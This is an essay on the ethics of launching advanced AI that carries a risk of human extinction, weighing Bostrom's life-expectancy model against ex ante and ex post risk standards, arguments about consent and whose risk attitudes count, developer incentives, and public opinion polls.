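In the simplest model in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone still raises life expectancy. A commenter proposed testing the model by comparing that launch with killing 97% of people for certain and giving the other 3% lives of 1,400 years. The two score the same in the model, because average life expectancy is 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years in both cases, compared with 40 today. Bostrom had noted this equivalence in a footnote. The commenter thought nearly everyone would find the killing horrible.

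The problem remains at lower risks. The commenter calculated that if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, life expectancy is highest if people launch when the risk reaches 32%. In expected deaths, that is equivalent to the certain death of about 2.6 billion people so that the rest can live far longer. Charles Jones's planner would likewise treat a 10% chance of extinction the same as 800 million certain deaths.

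Bostrom replied that his simplest model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, not which risks are acceptable. He added that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from letting technology advance. Even a lottery that gives everyone the same chance produces extremely unequal results, which some people care about.

Nobody has agreed to either case, so consent doesn't distinguish the two. Fairness of chances doesn't either if a lottery picks the survivors, since each person then has a 3% chance of living, as with the launch. The commenter suggested that the lottery could pick whole groups of family and friends, so that few survivors would lose the people they love.

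Part of the difference is that someone has to carry out the killing. To remove that part, suppose somebody releases a medicine into the world's water supply that kills a random 10% of people as a side effect and greatly lengthens everyone else's life. An AI, by comparison, has a 10% chance of killing everyone and otherwise greatly lengthens everyone's life. Each person has a 10% chance of dying either way. The medicine is certain to kill 800 million people, and only the others benefit. With the AI, there is a 90% chance that nobody dies, and everyone gains or loses together. That probably explains why the AI seems less outrageous.

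But only the AI could end humanity. Pettigrew recalls the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than that between peace and the smaller war. If survivors could rebuild within a thousand years and humanity could then last for the rest of a billion years, the smaller war would lose about 8,000 billion years of life. Killing the last 1% as well would take away over a million times as many.

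The commenter concluded that anyone who gives even slight weight to future generations should consider Bostrom's 97% gamble worse than the killing. At a 10% risk the choice is harder, because the AI will probably have no victims. Someone who counts only people now alive could reasonably prefer the AI gamble to the medicine. On the impersonal view the medicine is much less bad, and a model that treats the two alike makes the AI gamble look far better than it is.

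### Prospects beforehand and harm afterwards

Philosophers distinguish two standards for judging whether it is acceptable to impose a risk on other people. Under the ex ante standard, a risk is acceptable if it improves everyone's prospects, as judged before anyone knows how things will turn out. Under the ex post standard, whether it is acceptable depends on whether the people who end up harmed in the possible outcomes would have a serious complaint.

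Suppose everyone has 40 years left, and a technology gives each person a 60% chance of 80 more years and a 40% chance of immediate death. The gain and loss are equal, the odds are better than even, and the gamble raises average remaining life from 40 to 48 years. The technology could succeed or fail separately for each person, like the medicine, or for everyone at once.

| | Separate results | Shared result |
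|---|---|---|
| Each person's average remaining life | 48 years | 48 years |
| Deaths | About 3.2 billion, almost certainly | None (60% chance) or 8 billion (40% chance) |
| Inequality between people afterwards | Very large | None |

Under the ex ante standard, both versions are acceptable if each person would take these odds for themselves. Under the ex post standard, the separate version looks very bad, because about 3.2 billion people will lose everything so that others, who already had 40 years, can have 40 more. The shared version is easier to defend because it has a 60% chance of leaving nobody with a complaint. It may still fail, since dying now is a stronger complaint than missing some extra years at the end of a normal life. The ex post standard can therefore rule out a gamble that everyone wants to take.

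Both standards have uncomfortable implications when applied strictly. Air travel is convenient for most passengers but is almost certain to kill some of them, so a strict ex post standard might require grounding every plane. A strict ex ante standard would allow a government to kill 3.2 billion people chosen by lot, provided the survivors gained enough.

The two standards can also lead to different choices if people dislike risk. Suppose everyone uses Buchak's rule with r(p) = p². Each person then values the gamble at 0.36 × 80, or about 29 years, and would rather keep their 40. A planner with the same attitude might apply the rule to humanity's total years of life instead. In the separate version, that total is almost certain to rise from 320 billion to about 384 billion, so the planner sees hardly any risk and accepts the gamble. This causes about 3.2 billion deaths, even though all eight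 billion people would have refused.

In *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen (2024) shows that the conflict can arise even when two options have equally good results. Afryea and Beom-seok are equally rich, have the same attitude to risk and make the popular choices in Allais's puzzle. Someone draws one of 100 tickets, which pay as follows.

| Tickets | Option E | Option F |
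|---|---|---|
| 1–89 | Afryea $1 million, Beom-seok nothing | Afryea $1 million, Beom-seok nothing |
| 90–99 | Afryea $5 million, Beom-seok $1 million | Afryea $1 million, Beom-seok $5 million |
| 100 | Afryea nothing, Beom-seok $1 million | Afryea $1 million, Beom-seok nothing |

Afryea and Beom-seok both prefer F. It guarantees Afryea $1 million, and it gives Beom-seok a 10% chance of $5 million instead of an 11% chance of $1 million. But whichever ticket comes up, E and F pay out the same sums and can differ only in who gets which. Someone who cares only about how good the results are should therefore be indifferent between them. Mogensen argues that anyone who wants to justify the choice to the two people it affects has to pick F.

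### Whose caution should count

Buchak proposes that when we choose on another person's behalf, we should use that person's attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. Mogensen reports that she puts the limit of reasonable caution close to caring five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half, so that a one-half chance of something better is given a weight of only one-sixth.

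If we extend that to other probabilities with a curve of the form r(p) = pⁿ, the exponent is about 2.6 and a symmetric gamble needs a 76% chance of success. Noosphere89's genetic upgrade has a 70% chance, so a person could then reasonably accept it for themselves but would have no right to give it to a stranger.

Pettigrew thinks this default is too strong, because it would forbid a risk even if there were only a one-in-a-million chance that the other person was so cautious. It would also make nuclear power hard to justify, because some reasonable people consider it too dangerous. When a choice could harm a group, he proposes averaging the attitudes to risk of everyone affected, giving extra weight to the cautious.

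Pettigrew's example is a party of eight climbers, roped together below a dangerous stretch of mountain. If the leader falls there, everyone will fall with her. The weather is closing in and she can't consult the others, but she knows that five would go on and three would turn back. He thinks she should turn back, although most of the party would disagree.

Suppose the three cautious climbers have r(p) = p² and the other five maximize expected utility. In a symmetric gamble, the three need a 71% chance of success and the five need 50%. A plain average of their risk functions requires 59%, but counting each cautious climber twice raises this to 63%. With that extra weight, a group with the same mix of attitudes could therefore reject a 60% gamble on AI that it would accept under a plain average. Pettigrew doesn't say how large the extra weight should be.

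#### People who might never exist

Buchak extends her default to decisions that mainly affect future people, because nobody can know their attitudes to risk. Pettigrew uses a similar principle to argue that even people who don't mind risk should choose cautiously on behalf of future generations. Mogensen objects that the reason for respecting people's attitudes to risk doesn't apply to people whose existence depends on the choice.

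The case of Afryea and Beom-seok suggests that respect for people means looking at each person's prospects and then combining them. But someone who will exist only if things turn out a certain way has no complete set of prospects. Mogensen finds it incredible that a person who never exists has a level of welfare, even zero, any more than they have a height. If we leave such people out, we can't use respect for people's attitudes to risk to decide about the far future.

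He also tests a fix that first works out how good each possible population is from its members' own prospects, then applies the risk function to the results. In his example, an option's score drops from 6.67 to 4.56 just because it might create one more person with a life worth living, without making anyone else worse off. The extra person makes two possible populations identical, so the rule treats them as one and penalises the same uncertainty twice.

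Pettigrew answered an earlier draft by arguing that decision-makers have to justify only the attitude to risk they use, not the final choice. Mogensen doesn't think this would satisfy Afryea and Beom-seok. A decision-maker who applies the risk function to the total will rank E and F equal under any attitude to risk, and so can't claim that choosing E took the two people's attitudes into account.

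Mogensen's objection removes only the extra caution that Buchak and Pettigrew wanted to add for the sake of later generations. The eight billion people now alive exist whichever choice a developer makes, so their attitudes to risk can count in the normal way and still support Buchak's case for caution about AI.

#### Consent instead of caution

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, doubt that we should defer to other people's attitudes to risk unless we are their legal proxies or elected representatives. If a person's attitude to risk is only a personal judgement about how to pursue their goals, others have little reason to follow it. If it reflects what is in that person's interest, we get cases like Afryea and Beom-seok's, where one option is better for each person but no better overall. Suppose a policy-maker could choose the option they both prefer only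 by making a third person worse off. It is hard to see how the policy-maker could justify this to the third person, whose loss would only change which of the two gets which prize.

They also see no principled reason to give cautious people extra weight, since someone who misses a great opportunity because others were timid has a complaint too. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think the climbers' leader should turn back for a simpler reason, which is that going on would expose people to serious harm without their consent. This also explains why a surgeon may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a consenting patient without first finding out how cautious the patient is in general. And it explains why we may give a friend a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash, since the ticket can't harm the friend.

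Future people raise a further difficulty, because our choices may affect how cautious they are. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine someone who could have a child in their turbulent twenties, with an even chance of a very happy or very unhappy life, or a different child in their thirties who would certainly have a satisfactory one. The first child would grow up cautious, and by that child's attitude to risk the parent should have waited. The second would grow up bold, and by that child's attitude the parent should have taken the gamble. The parent will therefore have chosen wrongly by the attitude of whichever child they have. Developers who tried to follow future people's attitudes could face the same problem if a world with advanced AI would produce bolder or more timid people than a world without it.

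Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also reject Pettigrew's conclusion that risk-averse people should hasten extinction. People who fear a long miserable future could instead work directly against its likely causes, such as permanent totalitarianism. They count racing towards advanced AI among the realistic ways of hastening extinction, but point out that it might instead leave humanity alive and powerless, which is close to the outcome cautious people most want to avoid.

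They say only that a duty not to impose serious risks of harm on people without their consent fits common intuitions better than Pettigrew's rule, not that the duty exists. It also seems the more natural objection to the AI gamble. If there is such a duty, improving the odds from 60% to 70% doesn't make it acceptable for a company to launch. A much smaller risk might be acceptable, since we let people drive past our houses without asking us. An elected government would also have a better claim than a company to accept the risk for its own citizens, though not for anyone else's.

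### The developer's stakes and everyone else's

Developers who risk everyone's lives also risk their own, which gives them some reason to be careful. But they stand to gain much more than other people do. Suppose each person would lose 100 units of utility from extinction and gain 20 from success, through better medicine and cheaper goods. For an ordinary person, the gamble is worth taking only if the chance of success is above 83%. The head of an AI company would also gain wealth, power and a place in history. If these are worth another 80, the developer's possible gain equals the possible loss, and any chance of success above 50% is enough. At 70%, the developer's expected gain is 40, while an ordinary person's expected loss is 16.

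This can happen even if the developer estimates the odds perfectly and everyone agrees on them, so it is a separate problem from the unilateralist's curse. The developer's stakes also differ from everyone else's in disasters short of extinction. A company worth $1 trillion that causes $10 trillion of damage can lose only $1 trillion, and other people bear the remaining $9 trillion. Courts can make the company pay up to that limit, but after an extinction nobody would be left to sue or to pay.

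Companies can also gamble too little. A company that sells a cure collects only part of what the cure is worth to patients, so it may turn down a gamble that would be good for society.

The direction is clearer for safety spending. In Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the planner would in some scenarios give up at least 10% of consumption each year to avoid even small risks of extinction. A company that paid to reduce such a risk would bear the full cost, but nearly all the benefit would go to people outside it.

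### What risk the public would accept

Surveys can't replace consent, but they give some idea of what people would say if a developer asked. Noetel (2026) reports in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* that half of the 933 Australians in a survey would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

If those people are maximising expected utility, they consider the catastrophe at least 99 times as bad as the benefits are good. Concern for their own lifespans can't explain this, because someone with 40 years left would lose 0.4 years on average from a 1% chance of immediate death and gain almost 20 from a 99% chance of 20 more years. They may care a great deal about humanity's survival, or they may not believe the offer. Only 23% of the Australians trusted technology companies to make AI safe.

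In the survey, 80% of respondents also said they would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. A majority supported even 50-year delays. These answers conflict with a calculation that counts only people now alive. At current death rates, almost 8% of them would die during a ten-year wait. If success would save everyone still living, launching now would save 95% of people on average, and waiting would save about 92%. Respondents may not have had those deaths in mind, so their answers don't show that they would accept them.

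Of the Australians, 94% wanted AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Noetel compares the risk that expert forecasters see in AI to five Dreamliners crashing every day, or at least 4,000 times the risk from flying. He seems to turn a small chance of one vast disaster into a steady number of certain deaths, the step that the commenter on Bostrom's paper objected to. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) uses a similar image, in which Boeing's head of safety tells passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Unlike those passengers, who could choose not to fly, people cannot opt out of an AI catastrophe.

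Americans seem more divided when making AI safer could mean falling behind other countries. In a September 2026 poll by Public First for Politico, 43% would accept the United States falling behind to make AI safer, while 37% would take the risk to keep its lead, according to *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. The poll also found that 48% favoured pausing work on more advanced systems, while 31% wanted development to continue. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

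Other polls measure worry, which isn't the same as refusing a risk. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a threat to human survival. But in a poll of 3,008 registered voters presented in Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction and only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Some who thought extinction likely may not quite believe their own answer, and others may doubt that their vote could change anything. Either way, people's answers to a hypothetical trade between risk and benefit are a rough guide to what they would decide if the choice were theirs.
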